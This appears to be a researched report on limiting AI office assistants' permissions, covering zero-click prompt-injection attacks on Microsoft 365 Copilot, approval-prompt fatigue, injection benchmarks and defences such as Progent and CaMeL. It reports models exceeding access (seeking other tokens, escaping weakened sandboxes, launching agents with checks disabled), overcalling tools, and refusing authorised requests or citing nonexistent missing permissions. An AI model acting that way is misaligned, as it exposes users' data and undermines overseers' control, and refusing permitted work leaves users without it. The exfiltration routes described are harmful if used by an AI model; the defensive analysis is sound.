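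Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no sign that criminals had used the attack. Microsoft says customers don't need to do anything to resolve the vulnerability. The patches should protect against new attacks, but they would not necessarily delete a false memory that Copilot had already saved.

### ReLeak found three more ways out

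The team behind EchoLeak, now Cato AI Labs, disclosed three further attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026 in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). As with EchoLeak, the attacker supplied one email. The user did not have to open it, click on anything or approve a permission (Pixel Magazine, *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos*, 2026). The attack began when the user asked Copilot an ordinary question about work and Copilot retrieved the email.

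The attacks differed in how the data left. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the routes:

- Copilot put confidential information into an image address, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server.
- Copilot saved an Office or PDF file containing a link with confidential information in it. The information left when Microsoft's background systems processed the file.
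- Copilot ran Python code in a sandbox that was supposed to have no network access. The researchers got around the restriction and sent the data out directly.

The route through saved files is the easiest to overlook, because a reviewer would probably classify "create a Word document" as writing, not as contact with the outside world. The permission became a way to send data only because another Microsoft system later acted on what Copilot had written.

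Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on 17 September, the one involving saved files on 11 November and the one involving Bing on 15 November, all on its own servers. Cato knew of no affected customers, but concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

The record gives Cato some support. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, which sent data through Bing, in early June, and Cato reported another route through Bing later that summer. Lahav also described an escape from Copilot's sandbox in August. There were flaws beyond the named attacks, such as the one that Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded in May. Cato and Varonis sell security products and benefit from alarming findings, but Microsoft's fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real.

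### What each limit would have changed

The table considers how three possible limits would have affected each attack. "Less read access" means Copilot could open fewer of the user's files and messages. "No outside channel" means nothing Copilot produced could cause a request to an outside server, even through another Microsoft service. The judgments are based on how the attacks worked, and nobody has tested them by repeating the attacks with these limits in place.

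| Attack | Less read access | No outside channel | No write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Smaller leak | Prevented | No effect |
| SearchLeak | Smaller leak, but the user's own mail still exposed | Prevented | No effect |
| Word document | No effect | No effect | Prevented, but Copilot could no longer draft or edit |
| CoSnitch: theft from connected accounts | Smaller leak, and none from accounts the user had not connected | Prevented | No effect |
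| CoSnitch: false memories | No effect | Prevented only if Copilot also could not open web pages | Prevented, if this included memory |
| ReLeak: images | Smaller leak | Prevented | No effect |
| ReLeak: saved files | Smaller leak | Prevented | Prevented |
| ReLeak: code | Smaller leak | Prevented | No effect, unless it also stopped Copilot from running code |

Making Copilot ignore email from outside the company would have done more against EchoLeak and ReLeak than restricting its access to confidential files, because the attacker's instructions would never have reached it. Most permission settings are designed to limit what an attacker can steal. Ignoring outside email is harder to accept in a mailbox assistant, since answering people outside the company is much of what a mailbox is for.

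The column for outside channels shows the best results, but it assumes those channels are fully closed, which Microsoft did not achieve. Copilot already restricted image addresses and isolated its code. The attacks still succeeded because a permitted service passed data on, a safeguard ran too late or a sandbox leaked. To close the outside channel, a developer has to consider every system that might act on the assistant's output, including the browser that displays it and any background service that scans it.

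### Who receives the answer

In each theft, Copilot read data its user was entitled to read, and the data then went to someone who was not entitled to it. Kolhe (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* that this is a general fault in how companies control AI agents. The system checks permission when the agent retrieves the data but does not check who will receive the output.

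The problem can arise without an attacker. Kolhe borrows an example from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in to online services. A chief financial officer adds an AI agent to a group chat and lets it use the officer's access. A junior analyst in the chat asks about the quarter's pay budget. The agent opens the relevant spreadsheets, which the officer is allowed to see, and posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's pay to everyone in the chat.

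Kolhe proposes identifying everyone who will see the answer before the agent retrieves anything, then letting the agent use only data that all of them may see. Suppose the financial officer can open 400 files and the analyst can open 60, including 50 that both can open. In a chat between the two, the agent could use only those 50. If a contractor who could open just three of the 50 joined the chat, the agent would be limited to those three. The rule is strict and easy to understand, but it might leave an agent in a large group with almost no data to use.

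Checking before retrieval has an advantage over filtering the answer afterwards, because an agent that never opens the salary file can't reveal a salary by accident or paraphrase one in a way that a filter misses. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells access controls, and so has a commercial interest in the idea, but the argument holds without the product.

Checking the audience is less convincing as a defence against hidden instructions. Kolhe counts EchoLeak as an example, because the system checked the victim's permissions but not the attacker's address. But the only apparent audience was one employee asking Copilot a question in private, so an audience check would have allowed the answer. To stop EchoLeak, the system would also have had to treat the server behind the image as a recipient, and the Teams service hid that server behind an approved address.

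An attack on another company's assistant shows the same difficulty. According to Kolhe, Noma Security found in 2025 that hidden instructions in a web enquiry form could make Salesforce's Agentforce leak customer records when an employee later asked about the enquiry. Salesforce restricted where data could go, but its approved list still included a web domain whose registration had expired. An attacker could buy the domain for $5 and receive the records there. A check on recipients therefore depends on accurate information about who controls each destination.

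The check would not have helped with the Word document either. The colleague who received the altered report was allowed to read it, as was everyone else in the chain. The harm came from the false figures and hidden instructions, which no check on who could read the file would have caught.

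## Can user approval or a careful model replace narrow permissions?

Narrow permissions make an assistant less useful, because it can't help with a file it can't open. Many developers therefore leave permissions broad and instead ask the user to approve actions and train the model to ignore hidden instructions and keep to its task. These safeguards make harm less likely, but if they fail, a misled assistant can still reach everything its permissions allow.

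### What makes a prompt worth reading

An approval step has to cover the action that could do harm. ChatGPT for Google Sheets had a setting for approving edits, but PromptArmor's script ran without triggering it.

The approval prompt also has to show what the assistant is about to do. Claude for Excel once asked users to approve a visualization without showing them the formula that leaked their data. If the prompt only says "Allow this action?", the finance employee has to guess, but if it names the workbook and the outside address that will receive it, the employee can spot the problem at once. But showing everything is not always enough, because many people who work with budgets can't judge a page of code.

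Prompts must also be rare enough that people read them. If an assistant asks before each of 60 cell edits, the employee will have clicked "approve" 60 times before a request to send the workbook appears.

### How people respond to prompts

The best recent figures on user approval come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, traditionally asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. The company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

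Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more closely than commands because a plan describes a whole piece of work, but they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Anthropic got stronger evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

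The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they used an environment built for the study and had no projects of their own to lose. But that does not easily explain why they did worse as they saw more prompts, since the stakes were equally low throughout.

Many users also switch the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

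### A second model as the approver

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a separate model reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for Claude Code on several plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw.

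The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the assistant's proposed actions, but not the files and web pages the assistant has read. Hidden instructions in a spreadsheet therefore cannot reach the reviewer directly, but they can still mislead the assistant into proposing an action that looks like something the user wanted.

An early version did less well on real mistakes, missing 17% of the 52 actions Anthropic tested in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully, though the experiment suggests that few people do.

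### How often hidden instructions still work

How often prompt injection succeeds depends on the model and on what it is doing. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's published account of how it tested the model. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

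Newer models resist prompt injection better. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside AI security company. In July, Trajectory Labs ran a test that Anthropic had commissioned, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or fraud.

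| Model and setting | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

These results are encouraging for Anthropic's models, but they come from coding agents with browser tools, not office extensions. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who tuned them against the current model might do better. OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the figures, so its rate may have changed.

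### Why a low rate can still be high over many attempts

An attacker who can email a company can try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. But if the attacker emails each of a company's 5,000 employees once, even a 0.1% rate gives more than a 99% chance that at least one assistant will follow the attacker's instructions.

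Real attempts are not fully independent. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts a 79% chance of success after eight attempts, but the attacks on Opus 4.6 reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Attacks probably failed nearly every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. The formula can therefore overstate the risk from repeating an attack, though an attacker who learns from failures may raise the success rate above 17.8% per attempt.

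The Trajectory Labs test also can't show that attacks on these models never work, though its result of zero successes is good evidence that they rarely do. If the true success rate were 0.4%, 720 independent attempts would all fail about 6% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who sent 500 emails would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Do models respect the permissions they are told about?

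A model might do better if it knew who wrote each document and what its user was allowed to do. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but the model should carry it out in one and refuse it in the other.

In one pair, the user asks the assistant to complete the tasks in a memo, which include emailing a client's contact list to a named person. The assistant should send the list in the half where a verified colleague wrote the memo, but not in the half where the memo came from an outsider whose identity the system could not verify. Other pairs differ in whether the permissions in force cover the action. A model passes a pair only if it gets both halves right, so a model that always refuses passes none.

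The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They first gave the models no information about authors or permissions, which made the two halves look identical. They then added a list of permissions and a label naming each document's author. Finally, they calculated what would have happened if software had also blocked every unauthorised action.

| What the model had | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests completed | Pairs passed |
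|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authority | 40% | 61% | 5.8% |
| Author labels and permission list | 86% | 63% | 49% |
| The same, with perfect blocking by software | 100% | 63% | 63% |

The labels and lists made models much better at refusing unauthorised requests, but models still carried out about one in seven. They also failed on more than a third of authorised requests. In 22% of a sample of 500 such failures, the model refused because the material was sensitive, even though the user had permission to use it. In another 12%, the model cited a missing permission that the system had never reported as missing.

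Models varied widely around these averages. With full information, four models, including GPT-5.4, refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best balance and passed 64% of pairs.

Siu and colleagues ran these tests in April and May 2026, and newer models may score better. Some of the failures occurred because the tests stopped each attempt after five turns. But most of the problem remains without the attempts that reached this limit, since excluding them raises the completion rate only to about 67%.

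### Doing more than the user asked

An assistant can also use too much of its access when nobody is attacking it. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 720 requests in eight areas, including banking, healthcare and email. Each area had six tools for retrieving personal data. For each request, the researchers identified the smallest set of tools that would answer it, then counted how many the model called.

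On average, the seven models tested called 1.72 times as many tools as necessary. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio, 1.18, but it also missed more of the tools it needed. DeepSeek-v4-Pro had the highest, 2.39.

The wording of the request made the most difference. Models kept almost exactly to precise requests, but called about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary for vague ones. For example, when a user asked for an update on their finances, one response retrieved the savings balance, transactions, cards and full account details as well as the current account balance.

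This standard is strict, since someone who asks about their finances may well want more than one balance. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked people to judge 340 of the extra calls as if they had made the requests themselves. Participants judged 71% of the calls unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. Even when the request was vague, they judged nearly two-thirds of the extra calls unwanted.

The researchers also tried a two-sentence instruction telling the models to access only the minimum data necessary and follow the principle of least privilege. This lowered the average ratio from 1.72 to 1.18, but the models then called only 86% of the tools they needed. DeepSeek-v4-Pro's ratio fell from 2.39 to 1.32, while the share of necessary tools it called fell from 96% to 85%.

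Asking models to justify each call did not help. In a separate test on moderate and vague requests, it raised the ratio from 2.28 to 2.42, while asking them to remove unnecessary calls before acting lowered it to 1.74. A developer who wants a more careful model should therefore ask it to drop unnecessary calls, not just to justify each one.

### Written limits and enforced limits

A limit in a prompt, such as "Use only the open workbook", is text that the model reads along with everything else. The model may misunderstand it or give more weight to a later sentence. Software enforces a limit by checking each tool call against a rule and refusing those that break it, whatever the model has read. Google's scope for the open spreadsheet is meant to be enforced by Google's servers, which should refuse a request for any other file.

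Siu and colleagues tested how easily false text could override a written limit. They told the models that only labels from the system were valid, then put false author labels or permissions inside documents. Models followed the false information in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false permissions. The false text would not have affected a software check, because the check would not have read the document.

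Written limits can work well if nobody is trying to defeat them. The most effective measure that Zhang and colleagues tested was an instruction to use only the tools on a list. When the list contained exactly the tools a request needed, models almost never went beyond it and still called 95% of those tools. But the researchers knew in advance which tools each request needed, and a developer normally does not. When they added unnecessary tools to the list, the models made extra calls roughly in proportion to the number added. An office extension with access to 400 spreadsheets is similar if a request needs only a few of them.

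Enforcement software can stop an unauthorised action, but it can't make a model complete an authorised one, so perfect blocking would have raised the SudoBench score only to 63%. In 90 of the 135 pairs, the software could decide whether to allow an action by looking up a permission. In the other 45, it would need a record of which document had led the model to act, and ordinary permission systems do not keep one. Some experimental systems try to track this or to enforce a separate set of permissions for each task.

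Auto mode combines the two kinds of limit. Software reliably stops any action that the reviewing model rejects, but the model still has to judge which actions to reject. A fixed rule against opening other files would not depend on that judgment.

### Excess permission without an attacker

Anthropic has recorded cases of Claude misusing its access while trying to help. Claude deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a live database. In another case, an assistant hit a login error and began searching the computer for other tokens it could use. A spreadsheet assistant that cannot open a file might similarly look for another way in, perhaps by using a password from a different sheet.

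Newer models appear to do this less. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

This is a big improvement, and it suggests that training can change how a model treats access it was not meant to use. Still, 3.1% is about one scenario in 32. The rate could be much lower in ordinary use, because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

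The gap between the models matters to administrators because they may approve an extension once and keep it for years while its developer changes the model. If the extension has broad access, each new model changes the administrator's risk, even though the permissions on the consent screen stay the same.

While monitoring Mythos 5.1 in real use, Anthropic also saw the model start other agents with permission checks disabled to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. In outside testing, the same model exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

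### Permissions that have to stay

The case for narrow permissions is weaker when a developer cannot remove a permission without making the product useless, as with a mailbox assistant's access to outside email. Approval steps and better models are then among the few protections left, and they are worth having. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts is much less dangerous than one that works once in five, especially if the attacker gets only one attempt.

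The reply doesn't justify permissions the task doesn't need. Even a model that almost never follows hidden instructions has no use for 399 other spreadsheets while it updates the budget, and access to them would make a rare failure much more damaging.

Narrower permissions can also make user approval work better. If the assistant can edit only the open workbook and the user can undo its edits, the developer can allow most edits without a prompt. The assistant can then reserve prompts for actions such as emailing the budget outside the company, where the user can check the recipient and file name.

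## How can permissions be fitted to each task, and at what cost?

The permissions an AI extension needs depend on what its user types next, so a standing grant has to cover every task the user might ask for.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from programming. A coding assistant that uses an older type of token to sign in to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. It can use them in every repository (a project's collection of files) that its user can open. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. A token for just those two would be much safer, but it would be useless if the user next asked the assistant to fix a bug.

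Researchers have proposed several ways to fit permissions to each task, and an invented request helps to compare them. The finance employee asks an assistant to copy three prices from a supplier's sheet into the budget, which requires read access to one sheet and write access to three cells. The supplier's sheet also contains a hidden instruction to email the budget to an outside address, and the assistant has an email tool. Nobody has tested this request on the systems below, so the outcomes are predictions based on their published designs.

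### Finding the narrowest scopes for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts with the OAuth scopes that services already publish. The system uses each service's documentation to work out which operations each scope allows. If one scope allows everything another does and more, MiniScope ranks it as broader.

When a user makes a request, the model drafts a plan of the tool calls it expects to make. MiniScope then searches for the narrowest set of scopes that covers the plan. Each scope *v* has a cost, which is the number of operations it allows, and *x*(*v*) is 1 if the set includes that scope and 0 if it does not. MiniScope minimises

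Σ cost(*v*) × *x*(*v*)

on the condition that at least one chosen scope permits each call in the plan. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would not always give the best result, because several scopes can permit the same operation. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations.

The user can refuse the chosen scopes or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the model and checks every tool call against the granted scopes before passing it on.

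To let the model copy the supplier's prices, MiniScope would prompt the employee for permission to edit spreadsheets. If the hidden text led the model to add an email to its plan, MiniScope would also have to prompt for permission to send mail, and an employee who only wanted three prices copied would have good reason to refuse. But if, a month earlier, the employee had chosen "Always allow" for sending mail, the email would go out without a prompt.

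MiniScope finds the narrowest permissions for the model's plan, but the plan may include more than the task needs. OverAct found that models often call unnecessary tools. MiniScope also counts operations, not files, and its ranking merges scopes that allow exactly the same operations on different data. It might therefore treat access to two spreadsheets and access to all 400 as equally narrow. This is a guess, because Zhu and colleagues did not test MiniScope on Google Sheets.

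The MiniScope tests used artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Google Drive and Outlook. They measured how narrow the permissions were, how long the process took and how often users would see a prompt, but not how often attacks succeeded. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time, excluding the time users spend answering prompts. For requests involving several applications, the average running time rose from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds. Having a language model choose the scopes instead took 20.5 seconds, and the models' choices allowed up to 2.19 times as many operations on average.

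Zhu and colleagues also used the method to check existing products and found six connectors that had more permissions than their functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that allowed 50 operations when scopes allowing 32 would have been enough. A company could run this kind of check on its own connectors without adopting the rest of MiniScope.

### Checking each tool call against a list of rules

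A scope can allow an assistant to write to spreadsheets, but it cannot limit the assistant to three cells. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that can set such limits. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the values the model may give it. Progent checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the assistant has read any outside content. The rules may need to change as the assistant works. For example, if the user asks the assistant to do whatever is on a colleague's to-do list, nobody can tell which tools it needs until it has opened the list.

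After each tool call, a model decides whether the rules might need an update. It makes this decision without seeing the result of the call, which could contain hidden instructions. If an update seems necessary, the model reads the result and proposes new rules. Hidden text could mislead it at this point, so an ordinary logic program compares the proposal with the existing rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the existing rules *P* allow, new rules *P′* take effect automatically only if

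*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The new rules must not allow anything the old ones did not. Any other change needs the user's approval, given either directly or through a setting the user has chosen. An organisation can also add fixed rules that the model cannot override.

For the supplier's prices, the first rules would let the assistant read the supplier's sheet and write to three cells in the budget. Progent would block the email because no rule allows it. If the hidden text led the model to propose a rule allowing email, the logic program would flag it as widening the assistant's permissions, and the employee could refuse it.

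Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a separate test called ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both tests, the assistant completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent.

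The researchers got these results while automatically approving every widening of permissions, to imitate a careless user. The results are more convincing for this, because most people in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone reduced attack success to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from deciding what the task needed before reading anything. With a careful human reviewer, no attacks succeeded.

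Shi and colleagues do not report how much delay Progent adds. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) found that Progent added less delay than the paper's own proposed defence, which was also tested on AgentDojo.

Progent can sit between an existing assistant and its tools, so a developer does not have to redesign the assistant. But this kind of check works well only if each tool call is a small step. If an extension had one tool for running any script, as ChatGPT for Google Sheets apparently did, Progent would check the call to run the script but not each file the script opened. The developer would have to remove that tool or apply the rules to the operations inside the script.

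### Making the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. It does this by using two models (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps of the task. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from the outside content.

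Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels each value with its source and who may read it, and these labels stay with the value as the program uses it. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. Without these checks, hidden text might still change a value used in the plan, such as the recipient of a payment, even though it could not add a step.

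For the supplier's prices, the privileged model would write a program that reads the supplier's sheet, uses the quarantined model to extract three numbers and writes them to the budget. The hidden text would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot send email or change the plan. If the program accepted only numbers, the hidden text could not get a formula into the budget either.

The labels would matter if the employee had also asked the assistant to email the total to a manager. The plan would then contain an email step, and a policy could block that step from sending the budget to an address that came from the supplier's sheet.

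In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) independently tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked the attack in every run that finished. But it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary task runs, whereas with the checks off it completed 32 or 34, depending on the model.

Even with the policy checks off, attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 completed runs. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that the plan would never contain. On this test, separating planning from reading gave most of the protection, and the policy checks stopped a few remaining attacks but caused many tasks to fail. Those failures may be acceptable for bank transfers, but they are harder to justify for copying prices into a spreadsheet that the user can correct.

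CaMeL can also be slow. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, found that under attack CaMeL took an average of 165 seconds per AgentDojo task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3-70B, roughly 10 to 100 times as long as with no defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. Newer models may be faster, but few people would wait two minutes for a small task such as copying three prices.

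CaMeL's protection does not automatically carry over when one assistant gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested groups of assistants on an extended version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each assistant used it separately. None succeeded when the researchers also kept trusted instructions separate from outside data in the messages between assistants.

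### Showing the model what a permission costs

The systems above limit what a model can do after it has chosen an action. Parkinson and colleagues want the model to consider permissions while it is choosing. They cite a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six models chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time.

Under a proposed scheme called elastic least privilege, an assistant starts with a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow others within limits set by its owner, but borrowing uses up an allowance that refills over time. The organisation's security team also sets a ceiling that forbids dangerous combinations of permissions, however much allowance the assistant has left. Borrowed permissions expire automatically, and the assistant can return them early to save its allowance.

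The ceiling in their example forbids one session from combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something important. The session keeps a record of each of these even after the permission that introduced it expires, because the model may still retain what it read.

The price depends on how powerful the permissions are and how close the session is to the ceiling. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. If φ is the share of a forbidden combination already present, the cost per minute is

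total weight ÷ (1 − φ)

with an extra charge for repeated requests. For the supplier's prices, suppose the assistant has to borrow permission to read both sheets and write to the budget, a total weight of 5. The session contains untrusted text and sensitive data, two of the three forbidden elements, so φ is 2/3. The assistant would pay 15 units a minute out of an allowance that holds 600 in the paper's example. Permission to send email outside the company would add the third element, so the permission system would refuse it at any price.

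Whether the system would allow the copying depends on how the organisation labels writes. If every write is labelled as changing something important, the ceiling would also block copying the three prices. In the paper's example, only writes to public repositories carry this label, and a similar choice would let the assistant update a private budget.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a short simulation. An assistant fixing a software fault uses 93 units if it borrows write access only when needed, compared with 240 if it borrows read and write access for 20 minutes at the start. In a simulated attack, the allowance limits a misled assistant to eight private repositories, and the ceiling stops it from publishing them.

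The simulation uses values that the researchers chose to illustrate the idea. There are no measurements yet of attack or task success rates, or of delay. The researchers say that models might ignore the prices or leave tasks unfinished to save their allowance. The limits would still hold if the model ignored the prices, because separate software issues and withdraws the permissions.

The four systems also differ in who makes the rules and what has to be reliable for the protection to work.

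| System | Who writes the rules | What has to be reliable | What software enforces outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | The service defines the scopes and the user approves them | The user's decisions and the service's tools | The granted scopes, on every call |
| Progent | A language model, with approval for any widening; organisations can add fixed rules | The user's request and whoever approves changes | The rules, on every call, and the check for widening |
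| CaMeL | Developers write the policies, and the privileged model writes the plan | The user's request, the assistant's standing instructions, some tools and the policies | The plan and the policies |
| Elastic least privilege | The owner sets the baseline and limits, and the security team sets the ceiling | The software that issues permissions, the labels and the services' own access checks | The ceiling, the allowance and the expiry of permissions |

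### Permission for the task itself

An addition to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) lets a request for permission include details that ordinary scopes leave out, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. An AI extension could use it to ask to write to three cells in one budget. This works only with services that accept such requests.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this does not solve the problem for AI assistants because each tool call would still need its own permission. Of the 100 tasks in the paper's test, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. Some details are also unknown when the user gives permission. For example, if a user asks an assistant to pay a quarter of one account's balance from another, the assistant has to look up the balance before it can work out the amount.

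They propose sending the user's request, in ordinary language, to each service involved, where a language model works out which calls the request should lead to. The services sign the values they supply so that the next service can check where each one came from. If the account balance is $400, the bank accepts a payment of $100 but not $101. A service asks the user about any call that does not fit the request.

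For the supplier's prices, the service that holds the budget would allow changes to the three expected cells, and only with values from the right place in the supplier's sheet. Because the task involves no email, the mail service would require the employee's approval before sending one. In tests, the system accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls, but the researchers assume that requests are unambiguous. The approach would also need Google, Microsoft and other services to run a language model that interprets each request correctly.

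Under mandatory access control, an organisation sets rules that an assistant cannot change during a task, so permissions depend less on the individual request. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) labels each assistant, tool and database, then tracks how information moves between them. A rule can allow an information path, block it or require the user's approval. For example, a company could block any path from a supplier's sheet to the email tool.

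Ji and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded in their tests. The assistant completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one, with similar delay. Fixed rules are easy to audit, but they apply regardless of why an assistant is taking a particular path. The rule that stops the hidden instruction would also stop the assistant from replying to the supplier with a question about the prices, unless the user could approve an exception.

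### When the rules are wrong or missing

Enforcement software applies whatever rules it is given, including bad ones. Most of the attacks that still succeeded against Progent on ASB used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think even a person would struggle to tell them apart without knowing which ones to trust. Handwritten rules that used this knowledge reduced the attack success rate to zero.

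*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on correct and complete rules. It also warns that hidden instructions could loosen the rules during an update. The warning seems to refer to an earlier version, since Progent now requires approval each time it loosens the rules, but it still applies if the user has set the software to approve all such changes automatically.

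CaMeL requires developers to write a policy for each tool. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) warn that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with inconsistent and duplicated policies that nobody audits centrally. They work for a security company and propose their own improvements, but the concern is reasonable. A spreadsheet assistant with five tools would be much easier to manage than a company-wide assistant with hundreds.

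Labels can also be wrong. If someone setting up an elastic system labelled "create a Word document" as having no outside channel, the ceiling would not stop a leak through a saved file like the one in ReLeak.

Even if every label starts out correct, the software has to track it correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL sometimes treated untrusted values as trusted after the program inserted them into other text. They built their system, Randori, on software with computer-checked proofs that it tracks labels correctly. This removes one source of error, but someone still has to decide which data to label as untrusted.

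### How many prompts users would see

Fitting permissions to each task can produce more prompts than granting them once at installation. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that MiniScope would require confirmation for 18% to 60% of them, depending on how cautious the user was. One simulated user would have seen a quarter as many prompts as if each operation had needed separate approval.

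Progent required approval for 6% of rule updates on AgentDojo. That figure is not directly comparable with MiniScope's, which counts user requests rather than rule updates. Both results suggest that software can handle many decisions without asking the user.

Combining prompts may help too. In Parkinson and colleagues' simulated attack, the owner sees one request for access to 22 private repositories while the assistant is supposed to be summarising issues. This looks much more suspicious than 22 separate requests for one repository each. They point out that the explanation in the prompt should come from the permission system's own records, because a misled model could describe a harmful request as routine.

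### Useful tasks that fail

CaMeL's policy checks caused many failures because useful tasks often require an assistant to act on outside data. If a policy bars all untrusted values from the budget, the assistant cannot copy the supplier's prices. Garby and colleagues report that a different system with similar policies had the same problem, dropping from 15 to 8 completed tasks out of 21 in AgentDojo's Slack tests.

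Before reading any outside data, Randori's planning model can mark some of it as acceptable for a sensitive action. In the budget example, it could accept three numbers from specific cells in the supplier's sheet. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with this option and 30 without it. Because the policies stayed on, this seems a better compromise than switching them off, although an attacker could target each exception.

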